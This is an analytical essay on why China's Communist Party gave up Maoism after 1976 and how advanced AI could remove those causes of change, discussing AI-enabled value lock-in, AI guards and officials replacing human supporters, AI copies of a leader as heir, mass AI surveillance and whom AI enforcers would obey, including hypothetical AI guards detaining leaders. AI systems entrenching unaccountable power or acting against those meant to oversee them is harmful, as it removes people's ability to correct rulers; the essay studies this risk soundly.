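By 1978 it was possible, but only barely, to say such things. In December 1977 Hu Yaobang, then deputy head of the Central Party School, said in a speech on how to study history that people should judge the previous decade by practice, instead of relying on one document or one leader's speech. Torigian shows that Hu's purpose was fairly narrow. Many officials were still in disgrace on Mao's personal orders, and it was hard to clear them while those orders could not be questioned. On 11 May 1978 the newspaper *Guangming Daily* published an article using the slogan that practice is the sole criterion of truth. The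 article, which no top leader had commissioned, argued that people should change theories that fail.

The next night Wu Lengxi, who was helping to edit Mao's papers, telephoned the *People's Daily*, which had reprinted the article. He asked how the Party would stay united if everyone could decide which of Mao's directives were wrong. Wang Dongxing, who had supplied the guards in 1976 and now oversaw propaganda, demanded to know which Party centre held this opinion. The discussion would probably have ended there if Deng had not taken it up, with help from the army. Hua was cautious but did not suppress it. When a youth magazine wanted to print an article favouring the slogan, along with poems from a protest that Mao had condemned, Wang cancelled the issue. Hua answered that the editors could publish if they dared, and Wang had to pass this on.

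Torigian regards the debate mainly as a weapon that Deng took up against Hua. Even if so, it could still have mattered, because it gave people who had been afraid to criticise Mao's decisions a respectable way to do so. But the slogan was an instruction to look at results, and it didn't specify which results count. A committed Maoist could have accepted it and still argued that the Cultural Revolution was a success, because no capitalist had returned to power. The debate made it easier to abandon Mao's goals, but it didn't supply the goals that replaced them, which came mostly from the 1956 congress.

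By 1978, two things had changed since Lushan. Mao was no longer there to punish anyone, which again makes his death look decisive. The leaders had also suffered themselves. The famine killed villagers, but the Cultural Revolution reached the Politburo, and many of the leaders of 1978 had spent years in prison, in exile or under guard. Caplan suggests that Deng may have lost his revolutionary faith when Red Guards crippled his son. That is a guess, but it would be surprising if such experiences had taught these men nothing. This raises the worrying possibility that leaders don't learn much from a disaster unless it hurts them.

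Their successors will have to learn from records, which Koss finds are getting worse. For decades, Party historians censored what the public read but passed franker accounts to officials. Since 2017, inspectors have pressed them to drop the franker accounts. In the northern province of Hebei, inspection teams spent two months in each of the two official history offices and required a progress report six months later. The Party's own office received a list of 41 tasks. Its historians had to study Xi's latest statements every month, write a history of poverty relief that leads up to his campaign, and clean up their social media accounts. Koss connects this with slower growth, because a party that can no longer rely on rising incomes to justify its rule has more need of a glorious past.

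He calls the Central Committee's 2021 resolution a "document of political amnesia". This is a little unfair, since the resolution condemns the Cultural Revolution, but it does leave out much of the explanation. The 1981 resolution blamed the disasters partly on the concentration of power in one man, and Koss notes that this lesson was inconvenient for a leader preparing for a third term. A future Politburo might therefore know that Mao made terrible mistakes but have little idea how to recognise the start of another.

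### Comparison with other countries

In January 1977 an official named Xiang Nan reported to the leadership on a trip to the United States. Hua asked him to stay behind, and Xiang told him that inequality was worse in China than in America and that China should study what capitalism had achieved. According to Torigian, Hua said he believed it was true but warned Xiang not to say so in public.

Many more such trips followed in 1978. Deng went to Japan that October, where he rode the bullet train and visited a car factory where each worker produced many times as much as a Chinese car worker. The wealth of Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore was even harder to explain away, because people there shared much of China's culture and none of its central planning, and they were far richer. Tens of thousands of people a year were slipping out of Guangdong into Hong Kong.

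Caplan bases his theory on this kind of knowledge. He thinks a totalitarian state that wants to last should keep its future leaders from seeing better alternatives, but a state that does this will fall behind its rivals. To keep up, it has to let some of them see those alternatives, and some who do lose faith in the system.

The Great Leap Forward also began with a comparison to a richer country, so comparison alone does not explain the change. Mao knew that Britain produced more steel, and he concluded that China should smelt steel in its villages. A leader who sees that other countries are richer can tell that something is wrong, but he can blame too little zeal as easily as too much planning. The comparison probably persuaded people by 1978 because China had already tried zeal and failed, and because its leaders already cared about wealth, since evidence that capitalism is productive would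 not persuade someone who thinks it is evil.

The collapse of communism in Europe taught the Party something quite different. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, in *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party*, argues that the leaders drew four warnings from the events of 1989 to 1991, and responded to each:

| Threat to Party rule | Response |
|---|---|
| A stagnant economy | More room for private business |
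| Social and economic discontent | A wider social safety net |
| Subversive ideas | Support for home-grown culture |
| Political pluralism | Bringing possible rivals into the Party |

Dimitrov considers 1989 a far more dangerous shock than 1976. China's leaders knew that no communist regime had ever fallen because its founder died, but after 1989 they watched one government after another disappear. Yet the Party's goals changed more after 1976, while the changes after 1989 were mostly new ways to stay in power and keep the economy growing. Leaders who fear for their rule apparently have little patience for asking what it is for. Dimitrov thinks that all four responses are now reaching their limits and that the Party relies more and more on repression instead.

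Foreign countries have also become less attractive as models. Yeling Tan, in Chiu and colleagues' collection, describes a Party that sees the world economy as both an opportunity and a threat, and says the balance shifts after each crisis. When Xi presented the five-year plan in 2015, he used the word "security" five times, mostly about matters like food and the environment. When he presented the next plan in 2020, after American tariffs and export controls, he used it seventeen times and called security a "prerequisite for development". Leaders who expect rivals to exploit their weaknesses still compare themselves with those rivals, but they try to depend on them less.

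### People the Party needed

The Party could order farmers into the fields but could not make them work hard. Under the communes, a family that worked hard received little more than one that did not, and harvests suffered. In 1979 the state raised the price it paid for grain by a fifth.

The Party also needed engineers and scientists. In 1958 it had counted bourgeois intellectuals among the exploiting classes. In March 1978, at a national science conference that Hua had called, Deng declared that most intellectuals belonged to the working class. Their work had not changed, but the leaders wanted modern industry and weapons, and they could not get them from people they were humiliating. This need changed more than policy, because it led the Party to see a whole group of people as its own rather than as enemies.

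Business owners are the best example. Alice Miller argues that the Party admitted them as a precaution, because they had acquired enough money and organising skill to mount an effective opposition, and the leaders preferred to have them pursue their interests inside the Party. Bruce Dickson, an American political scientist who has surveyed Chinese business owners since the 1990s, found that most were content with a system that had made them rich. Dimitrov cites Dickson for the view that the Party adapted to the failure of Mao's economic policies by encouraging private business. After 1989, doing so also bound potential opponents to the Party.

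The Party's dependence on skilled people does little to explain why it chose growth. It depended on engineers in 1966 too, and Mao still let many of them go to work on farms. Being needed protects people only from leaders who want what they produce. If Mao preferred a poorer country without capitalists to a richer one with them, engineers could not threaten him by working slowly. But dependence explains rather well why the choice of growth lasted. Every year of growth gave the leaders more managers, exporters and private employers whom they could not easily do without, which made a return to class struggle more damaging.

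The Party also influenced business. Koss observes that the Party cells which once organised a revolution now give the leadership a hold over private companies. Although a businessman in the Party may have some influence on what it does, the Party has considerable power over whether he stays in business.

### Local experiments

In late 1978, eighteen households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide the collective's land and farm it separately. They knew this was forbidden and promised to raise the children of anyone imprisoned for it. The next harvest was much larger. Wan Li, who led the province, protected them and others who did the same. Deng praised the results in 1980, the central leadership endorsed household farming for the whole country in 1982, and nearly every village had adopted it by the end of 1983.

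Tan credits the changes in the countryside with most of China's growth in the 1980s. The more famous special zones on the coast began as a much more cautious trial. Foreign materials could enter the zones at low tariffs, while administrators still controlled trade everywhere else. If a zone had failed, the leaders could have closed it and lost very little. This makes experiments especially useful in a one-party state, where it is otherwise dangerous to propose that the whole country has been doing something wrong.

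Anhui had already tried household farming in 1961, after suffering some of the worst of the famine. Its leaders let most villages contract land to families, and food production recovered. The experiment seems to have worked about as well as the one in the same province in 1978. Deng defended the practice in July 1962 with a proverb to the effect that a cat's colour does not matter if it catches mice, but Mao condemned it within weeks and the villages had to stop.

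Mao disagreed that grain mattered more than keeping the land collective, and an experiment showing that families grew more grain than communes could not settle that question. Local trials helped leaders choose the means to an end they had already settled on. Over a longer period, the trials may also have slightly changed the end itself, because officials who had grown used to judging a policy by its harvests had less and less occasion to ask whether it was socialist.

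### Removing the causes one at a time

If Mao had lived another ten years, Maoism would very probably have lasted until his death. In 1975 Mao, who could see the damage the Cultural Revolution had done, put Deng in charge of repairing it. Deng set about restoring order in the railways, the steel industry and the universities. Conditions were close to those of 1978. The economy had much the same needs, other countries were just as rich, the Cultural Revolution had already done most of its harm, and Deng was the same man. Then Mao began to fear that Deng was undoing the Cultural Revolution itself, and in April 1976 Mao removed him. Mao's objection was enough to stop the change even with nearly every other cause in place.

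Mao's death alone was not enough to change the Party's values. If the radicals had struck first in October 1976, they would have taken over a Party whose doctrine already matched their views. They had little support in the army and might not have lasted, but class struggle could have continued for a few more years.

The effect of the disasters is harder to judge, but they rank second among the causes, well behind Mao's death. The 1956 congress put development first before there had been any famine, so if Mao had died that year, he would probably have left a Party committed to growth under central planning. By 1976, he had purged many of the leaders who held that view and promoted people who did not. The Cultural Revolution had to fail before the veterans could return and the radicals' defeat could be popular. Disaster also helped move the Party beyond its 1956 aims, since leaders who had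 seen only Liu's successes would have had less reason to try markets.

Maoism would probably have ended even if any one of the other three causes had been missing. If the Party had not needed skilled people, it could have made the same choice in 1978 but would have found it much easier to reverse. Without richer countries to compare China with, the leaders would still have been tired of class struggle, but they would have opened the economy more slowly and perhaps returned to 1950s-style planning. Local experiments mattered least, because without them the leaders would have wanted growth just as much but been worse at achieving it.

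The causes rank differently for the Party's admission of business owners in 2002. No leader had to die first, and no recent disaster had discredited the old rule. The main causes were the Party's need for the owners and its fear of what they might do outside its control. But by then the Party had wanted growth for more than twenty years, and this was a much smaller change.

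## What advanced AI would do to each cause of change

AGI could weaken each of the causes that led the Party to give up class struggle, some more than others. The effects depend heavily on whether the Party rules only China or dominates the world.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI could remove all four, so the failure of past regimes is weak evidence that future ones must fail.

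Some of these events remove a ruler and others change a ruler's mind. The category of foreign intervention, for example, includes both the defeat of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and, according to Caplan, Soviet officials' loss of faith when they saw richer societies. The objection from history is meant to hold even if the Party never loses power, so it relies on changes of mind. But removing rulers and changing their minds are hard to separate inside a ruling party. The arrests of October 1976 were a coup by one group of Party leaders against another, though the Party stayed in power.

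### Ruling China and ruling the world

For their strongest claims, Finnveden and his co-authors assume both AGI that pursues its builders' goals and an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Much depends on that dominance. Foreign pressure disappears only if no foreign powers are left. New technology has often brought new values, as farming brought hierarchy, partly because groups that adopted the new ways outgrew those that did not. A government can ignore this competition only if it is so far ahead that no invention would let a rival catch up. Dominance also makes AI easier to control, because a ruler who can forbid all rival systems can use slow and expensive methods to check his own.

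A Party that ruled only China would have none of these advantages. If it spent five years testing an AI general before trusting it with an army, it might face American AI generals five years more advanced. A very cautious institution could also halt technological progress so that no new situation tested its values, but if China did this, its rivals would overtake it.

China might still be safe from conquest. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that a single country could use AGI to lock in its institutions within its own borders. This could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world, or if it kept a stable share of power because defence had become much cheaper than attack. But military security would not stop people in China from noticing if their neighbours lived better. Comparison with other countries would therefore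 remain a cause of change if China and its rivals were all secure, but not under a world government.

The table describes a Party that rules only China, except where it mentions world dominance.

| Cause of change | What AI could remove | What it would leave | What it might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's death | Death from old age, and the need for a human heir | Changes of mind during a long life, and disputes over who controls the AI | Copies of one leader's judgement in every office |
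| Disaster, and the freedom to admit it | Blunders based on false reports, and the leaders' own exposure to harm | The leaders' power to decide what counts as failure | Accurate figures that local officials cannot falsify |
| Comparison with other countries | The public's view of life abroad, and under world dominance the other countries themselves | Rivals whose wealth and weapons the leaders can see | Faster competition, with less time to catch up |
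| People the Party needs | Reliance on soldiers, officials, engineers and business owners | Reliance on whoever builds and directs the AI | The means to start an upheaval without wrecking the economy |
| Local experiments | Secret trials like the one in Xiaogang | Trials that the leaders order | Simulations of a policy before anyone tries it |

### Xi's succession

Xi will be 74 when the next Party congress meets in the autumn of 2027. A fourth term would keep him in office until 2032, twenty years after he became general secretary. Wu (2025) argues that Xi effectively abolished the Party's term limits when he took a third term in 2022, and sees no serious challenge to a fourth. Czin (2025) argues in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* that the main uncertainty about the congress is whether Xi will name an heir. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026)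 reports that few observers expect him to.

Xi has good reasons to delay choosing a successor. In Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), three researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute say that the more power he concentrates, the harder it is to prepare anyone to inherit it, and that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions he cannot fully predict or control. The article mentions Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, as someone to watch, but there is no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. Neil Thomas, one of the three researchers, told The New York Times that immediate crises could keep taking priority over a succession plan.

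An ordinary succession could still change the Party. In an essay on what might follow Xi, Thomas thinks Xi's legacy may survive with only small adjustments. He sees a risk of more militarism and tighter control, but also a chance of more tolerant politics and a more market-oriented economy. If AGI arrives before 2032, Xi will probably decide how China uses it, and he could use it to postpone or avoid a succession.

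### Rulers who do not age

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about longevity as they walked to a military parade in Beijing with Kim Jong Un. Xi said that "these days at 70 you are still a child", in To Vima's translation. Putin replied through an interpreter that doctors could keep transplanting organs and that people might even achieve immortality. Xi said that people might soon live to 150. *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (Oman Observer, 2025) reports that the state broadcaster's live feed carried the exchange.

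Troianovski and Buckley, in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, treat the exchange as small talk, and it is poor evidence of any plan. A series of new livers would probably not help much anyway, because ageing affects the whole body, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). But AGI could greatly speed up medical research, and a ruler would be among the first to benefit. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

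Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, tried to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He used databases of political leaders and a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises the risk of losing power. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four years longer than the actual average of about twelve. Few dictators die peacefully, and most are brought down by dangerous people around them. The risk is highest just after they take power, before they have removed their competitors. Caplan had taken the opposite view on the same podcast, giving an 80 percent chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

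Sandberg's four extra years come from ending ageing while rivals remain, but AI might remove the rivals as well. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the risk of losing power is the same every year. An average rule of 12 years then implies a yearly risk of 1 in 12, and the 16-year average without ageing implies 1 in 16. The difference, 1 in 48, is the risk from ageing. If AI guards removed every other risk, the average rule would rise to 48 years. If medicine then ended ageing too, nothing in the calculation would ever end the dictator's rule. Real risks are not constant, as Sandberg says, but the two kinds of protection together would clearly extend a dictator's rule far more than either would alone.

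His figure is also an average, while the fear is about exceptional cases such as Mao, who led the country for 27 years until he died of natural causes. Sandberg proposes term limits to keep people from staying too long in powerful jobs, but Xi has already removed his.

### A copy as heir

A leader might not even need to stay alive for his regime to continue. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI that closely imitated his personality, then putting a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the police and the army. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

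A copy of Xi would largely solve the problem that keeps him from naming an heir, since he could question it for years and learn exactly how it would decide. It would not be impatient to replace him unless its builders had also copied his ambition, which they might do by accident. Finnveden and his co-authors note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so exact copies of one person could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness. A copy trained on Xi's speeches might instead resemble him too little, taking the official doctrine more literally than he does.

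The Party's other leaders would also have to accept an AI copy of the leader. Those who had waited decades for promotion would have strong reason to declare the copy faulty, and whether they could act on this would depend on whom the guards obeyed. AI could therefore turn a struggle over who succeeds the leader into a struggle over who controls the systems he left behind. This struggle could still change the Party's goals, as the succession struggle of 1976 did, but it might happen only once.

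The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members but often change their values. People also change their values within a single lifetime. Software does not age, but its owners keep changing it, and it decays anyway. The Party fits his argument because it has outlived its early leaders and its goals have changed. Mao fits it too. In 1957, while in good health, he went in less than a year from accepting that the class struggle was largely over to calling it the main problem.

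Hanson is right that a longer life does not by itself keep a leader's values from changing, but his examples are weaker evidence about a ruler determined to prevent change. Nations change partly because new people keep joining them, and no nation has been able to bring back its founders as they were. Hanson also doubts that an AI system's values would form a separate part that its builders could hold fixed. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that values may be spread throughout an AI system, as they seem to be in people, so that learning new facts could alter them. They propose using freshly reset copies to check for such changes. This might work for AI officials, but it would not work for Xi unless he let an earlier version of himself overrule him.

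MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and desires, and that an extremist might prove his loyalty by giving himself an unshakeable preference for his political party. In an organisation that already demands constant proof of loyalty, ambitious members would find it hard to refuse to do the same. A Standing Committee of people who had done this could still change policy but would never put any goal ahead of Party rule.

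### Doing without people

*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes between rebellions that succeed because the regime's own supporters join them or stand aside, and rebellions that could succeed even against loyal defenders. AI soldiers and police that shared the regime's goals would eliminate the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would eliminate the second. In 1976, Hua could not have arrested the radicals without Wang Dongxing, who had to decide which side his guards would take. If the guards were machines, that decision might belong only to whoever controlled them.

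Xi's current difficulties show how much he still relies on people. Purges have reduced the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, from seven members in 2022 to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Disciplinary bodies punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026. In a speech published that October, Xi complained that officials ignored some directives and carried out others incorrectly, according to Infobae. Two researchers at the Brookings Institution wrote that he can replace the men but not the trust. A leader in that position would have an obvious use for AI officials that carried out every instruction and never built a following of their own.

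By late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could do much office work. Robots were much further behind, and no government was close to replacing its police or infantry with them. Even the leading laboratories could not guarantee that an agent would do only what they intended. The Party could therefore expect to automate much of its paperwork and surveillance well before it could do without armed men.

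The most thorough surveillance is still too expensive. Finnveden and his co-authors noted that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent enough computer chips to probably match a human brain's rate of calculation. At that price, giving each of China's 1.4 billion people a full-time AI watcher would cost about $120 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole world. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the annual cost to about $1.2 trillion, or about 6 percent of China's economy. A regime would probably need far less surveillance, since its main tasks would be to keep others from acquiring powerful weapons or escaping its reach.

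The Party's choice of economic growth has been hard to reverse because the Party depends on skilled people and business owners. Automating workers, by contrast, would make it easier to reverse. If the economy ran on AI, a future leader could confiscate every private company and send the engineers to the countryside without losing any production. Lowenthal expected Communist parties to avoid utopian projects because upheaval would become more damaging, but AI could make it less damaging again.

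If the Party's leaders no longer depended on other groups, the Party's values might change more easily in some respects, but only in directions the leaders chose. The leaders would be free from groups that had pushed them towards certain goals, such as prosperity, and from groups that had made those goals hard to abandon.

### Better information and safer leaders

AI would probably prevent an accidental repeat of the Great Leap Forward. Local officials exaggerated the 1958 harvests because nobody above them could check, but AI systems could count the grain using satellite pictures and storehouse cameras. A central plan run by AI might still be wasteful, but it probably would not take grain from starving villages because of exaggerated harvest reports.

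If advanced AI helps leaders avoid deadly blunders, it will save lives, but it will also remove occasions for changing course. The remaining failures might never hurt anyone powerful. The leaders of 1978 had been through the Cultural Revolution themselves, but AI guards could protect their successors from a similar upheaval.

China's attempt to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 shows how expense can force a change of policy. From 2020, officials used phone apps to control who could enter a building or board a train, and they locked down whole cities. The leaders dropped the policy in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities and while local governments were struggling to pay for tests and guards. Outsiders do not know whether the protests or the expense mattered more, but if machines had done the testing and guarding, the government could have afforded to continue for much longer.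 In this case the leaders changed their means, but costs can also draw attention to a bad goal, and AI would let leaders pursue bad goals more cheaply.

Comparison with other countries would become a somewhat weaker cause of change, even while China still had rivals. In Caplan's theory, a closed state must either fall behind or let some of its future leaders see how foreigners live. AI could spare the Party that choice by studying foreign science and weapons for it while keeping most Chinese people from seeing life abroad. The top leaders would still know if China was falling behind.

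That knowledge can have large effects. Finnveden and his co-authors illustrate foreign influence with Japan, which almost completely suppressed firearms during its long isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. At first the Japanese government wanted only to defend itself, but it fell within fifteen years, and its successors set out to remake the country. A Party with AI guards might survive such a shock, but it might still have to reconsider what it was trying to preserve.

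Advanced AI would make local experiments more accurate and less surprising. Leaders could try a policy in one county, measure its effects and simulate the results elsewhere. But the farmers of Xiaogang divided their land in secret, and AI surveillance would have exposed them within days. Discipline inspections may already be having a similar effect. Thomas told NPR that closer scrutiny could make local officials avoid risks and experiment less. Leaders can use trials they design to find out whether a policy works, but those trials are less likely to raise questions the leaders did not think to ask.

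### Questions that doctrine does not answer

AI would also create reasons for change that Mao and Deng never faced. The Party calls itself the vanguard of the working class, and its official principle is that people should be paid according to their work. If machines did nearly all the work, the Party would have to say who the working class was and what everyone else deserved. If treatments could extend life, it would have to decide whether to offer them to everyone or only to senior members. If AI systems came to have experiences, or if people could copy their minds into computers, it would have to decide whether any of them belonged to "the people" it claims to serve.

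Some answers would only adapt old goals to new facts. Others would change whose interests count, which is a change of values. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that any stated goal relies on concepts, and that if those concepts change meaning, it is unclear what becomes of the goal. A government that had to settle many such questions in ten years could end up with very different values without ever having decided to change them.

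This pressure might not last. MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring a great deal of new technology within years or decades, leaving less to discover afterwards. He compares history to a roulette wheel, unpredictable while it spins but certain to stop. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that if wars and political upheavals sped up along with everything else, leaders might need to stabilise society early just to keep power for their own natural lifetimes.

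AI advisers could push for revision too. A well-informed adviser that forecast well might tell the Standing Committee that its policies were defeating its own goals, something no official dared to tell Mao after Lushan. It might even find good arguments for different goals. Finnveden and his co-authors think it possible that all institutions willing to reason far enough about ethics would eventually behave in similar ways. If so, a Party that listened to its advisers could move far from its present values.

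But if the Party feared a change of values, it could use simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep people from seeing them, or it could stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Rivalry with other countries would do little to prevent this, because giving up moral philosophy may not put a country at any disadvantage, whereas giving up physics would weaken it in war. The Party has also long suppressed debate, and in 2001 it shut two Marxist journals.

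### Whether secure rulers would relax

Someone can want the United States to lead in AI and still think the Party would become gentler once nothing threatened it. On this view, governments police speech because talk can grow into revolt. If everyone knew that revolt was impossible, and small drones could disable anyone who turned violent, the leaders could safely let people complain. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this view some support, since a regime whose essential supporters were all reliable AI systems would have much less reason to control which ideas spread among the public.

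Authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed, even when their position looked safe. Xi has no serious challenger, yet he has kept purging officials, including his own allies. An optimist can reply that Xi obviously does not feel safe, and that AI would provide a security no ruler has yet had. That is fair, but it makes the prediction that a secure Party would relax hard to test in advance. A relaxed Party might also stop arresting people for what they said without changing its goals, and freedom to complain matters less if no complaint can change anything.

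MacAskill thinks that most of the beings in such a future would probably be AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences, and that parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. This could also make repression unnecessary in a more disturbing way, because a ruler would not need to watch a population designed to agree with him. The society would look tolerant, but it would have lost one of the ways a new generation can correct an old one.

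### Securing power in stages

The Party would not need all these technologies at once. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use each period of secure rule to prepare for a longer one, without ever needing a plan for permanent rule. For example, if the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will keep power for 10 years, they can use that time to develop the means of staying for another 20, and use those 20 to prepare for another 40.

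If each period carried a one-in-ten risk of failure, the chance of surviving ten in a row would be about 35 percent. If every period were ten years long, surviving all ten would mean lasting a century. If the first were ten years long and each later period were twice as long as the one before, it would mean lasting more than 10,000 years, with the same chance of success.

MacAskill's example is a world government. A Party that ruled only China would find each step harder, because its rivals would be developing their own technology at the same time. But the Party has a motive to try. In October 2026 the CPC Central Committee urged members to understand Party discipline as a way of "consolidating the Party's long-term governing position". Its leaders could take these steps just to secure the next decade, without planning for the next ten thousand years.

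The Party would secure its power first, and its values could stay open to change for some time afterwards, as in the gradual lock-in that Finnveden and his co-authors describe. MacAskill says that even a world dictator might choose to reflect on his values or give up power, though MacAskill thinks this is unlikely if the dictator never has to face an opposing argument. The best time for the Party to change its goals would therefore be early, while its leaders were still mortal and needed other people.

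The Party has ruled for 77 years, longer than MacAskill's first three periods combined, and it made its one major change of goals during what would have been the second. Mao had secured the Party's rule by then, but he had no way to preserve his own judgement, and his successors were able to reverse his goals within about two years of his death. A leader who used his first ten years to develop a way to preserve his judgement could prevent the next such reversal before he had decided which values he wanted to keep.

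## What the AI would be built to obey

If the Party staffed its police, army and ministries with AI systems, the builders would have to choose the systems' object of loyalty, meaning the person, office, text or doctrine they would obey. It could be Xi Jinping himself, whoever holds his post, the Party constitution, or Xi Jinping Thought.

The choice would make little practical difference today, because Xi holds the post, the constitution names him and the doctrine is his. Once he died or his colleagues tried to remove him, the choice would determine who, if anyone, could still change the Party's values.

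### A person, an office, a text or a doctrine

| Object of loyalty | Who could still change the Party's values | Procedure | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | That leader | He gives new orders | Nothing during his life, but after his death nobody would have the authority |
| An office | Each new general secretary | The Central Committee elects him, and he gives new orders | A predecessor who uses the AI to stay in office |
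| A text | Delegates to a Party congress | They amend the constitution | Leaders who control the choice of delegates, or an AI that accepts only one edition |
| A doctrine | Whoever has the authority to interpret it | They announce a new development of the theory | An AI that rejects the new interpretation |

If the AI obeyed one living leader, the Party's values could change whenever he changed his mind, as Mao did about class struggle in less than a year. The problem would come after the leader died, if the builders had told the AI to keep doing what he would have wanted. *AGI and Lock-in* lists a similar goal, based on a group's wishes instead of one person's, among those that AI could preserve. A living leader can listen to an argument or notice that a policy has failed, but after his death the AI would follow its own estimate of his wishes, and nobody could overrule it.

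MacAskill imagines a Stalin whose AI copies hold every post in the Politburo, the police and the army, which is the extreme case of loyalty to one person. No procedure for change would matter, because everyone able to vote or rebel would be Stalin or a copy of him. The copies might still change their minds, since they share a way of judging rather than a fixed list of policies. But an argument that failed to persuade one of them would probably fail with the rest, so the regime would have nobody like Peng Dehuai, who saw that the Great Leap Forward was failing while Mao was still defending it.

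Loyalty to an office would be more flexible only if the holder could be replaced by someone with new goals. If AI guards obeyed the general secretary without exception, he could have them detain the Central Committee the night before it voted on his replacement. To keep loyalty to the office from becoming loyalty to the man, the builders would have to make the guards put a written text above his orders and disobey him if he interfered with the election.

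The builders would also have to choose the right office for the AI to obey. In May 1989 the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using troops against the Tiananmen protesters, but the army answered to the Central Military Commission. Its chairman was Deng, who was never general secretary under the present system. One army commander refused to lead his men into Beijing and went to prison for it. Robot soldiers loyal to the commission's chairman would all have marched, whereas ones loyal to the general secretary would have stayed in their barracks.

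If the AI were built to obey the Party constitution, the Party congress would formally have the power to change the Party's values, because it can revise the text. But the Central Committee convenes the congress and sets the rules for electing delegates, so in practice the top leaders would still control most changes, unless the AI read the constitution literally and stopped them. The current constitution, in Qiushi's English text, forbids personality cults, guarantees secret ballots, prohibits any leader from placing himself above his Party organisation and lets ordinary members call for the dismissal of incompetent officials. An AI that enforced all this would change the Party more than any reform since 1978, although it would also have to enforce every member's duty to uphold Xi's "core position".

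What a doctrine requires depends on who may interpret it. The Party constitution requires members to uphold Xi Jinping Thought for the long term but also to develop it constantly. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill's definition of values includes those that contain "a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time", and this requirement is such a recipe, though a vague one. Deng's generation used the same vagueness in Mao Zedong Thought to reject much of what Mao had taught. If the final judge had been an AI trained on Mao's late speeches, it would probably have called their version a betrayal, and they could not have appealed.

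### The present line or the line of a given year

An AI could be built to obey what the Party centre, meaning its top leadership, says now, or to follow what the Party believed in a particular year. An AI loyal to the current centre would have helped Mao restore class struggle in 1957 and then helped Deng abandon it in 1978. It would make the Party's rule more secure but wouldn't stop its values from changing. An AI loyal to the beliefs of a given year would keep those values fixed, but it might endanger the Party's leaders. For example, if it held the Party's beliefs of 1969, it would have had good reason to arrest most of the Central Committee in December 1978.

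Suppose the Party had built such a system in 1956, just after the Eighth Congress. The congress had declared the struggle with the bourgeoisie won, put production first and removed Mao Zedong Thought from the Party's guiding ideology, as the encyclopedia article *Constitution of the Chinese Communist Party* records. When Mao redefined the principal contradiction a year later, the AI would have had no reason to follow him. It could have spared the Rightists and prevented the Cultural Revolution. It might also have prevented the famine, but that is less certain because the congress also wanted rapid industrialisation. But in the 1980s it would have shut down the melon-seed business in Anhui, because the congress had counted the end of private employers among its victories.

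Freezing the Party in 1969 would have been far worse. That year's constitution described class struggle as lasting throughout the long period of socialism, so the AI would have kept looking for enemies with no set end date. It would also have kept the communes and the class labels that ruined people's lives. The constitution included a forecast that imperialism was "heading for total collapse". An AI could correct that forecast as evidence came in, but only if its builders had separated the Party's factual beliefs from its goals, which the constitution mixed in almost every paragraph.

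The 1981 system is the hardest to judge because its behavior would depend on how much its builders made permanent. If they had fixed only the goal of economic development, it could have accepted the market reforms of 1992 as a better means to that goal. If they had fixed the entire 1981 resolution, it would have kept the market subordinate to the plan and limited private businesses to a few employees. In either case, it might have objected to Xi's concentration of power if it had learned the lesson that the leaders of 1981 drew from Mao's career.

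An AI whose values were frozen in 2026 would preserve the goal of national rejuvenation, the Party's leadership of everything and Xi's place at its core. Nobody can yet say which later improvements it would prevent. The delegates of 1969 did not think they were making a terrible mistake either, and the constitution they adopted contained a confident judgement about the whole future course of history.

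Leaders have a reason not to freeze anything, since they may want to change their own minds. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could not later revise. This reason weakens as a leader grows old and begins to fear his successors more than his own errors. The leaders of 1981 wanted to bind their successors, but they could only write a resolution and hope that later leaders would follow it.

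### The successor who fled

The constitution of 1969 also named Lin Biao, the defence minister, as Mao's "close comrade-in-arms and successor", and declared that he had most loyally carried out Mao's line.

By the summer of 1971 Mao had turned against Lin Biao and was touring the south to warn military commanders about him. On 13 September Lin, his wife and his son died when their plane crashed in Mongolia, apparently on its way to the Soviet Union. The Party accused Lin of plotting to kill Mao. Historians still disagree about how much of the plot was Lin's and how much was his son's.

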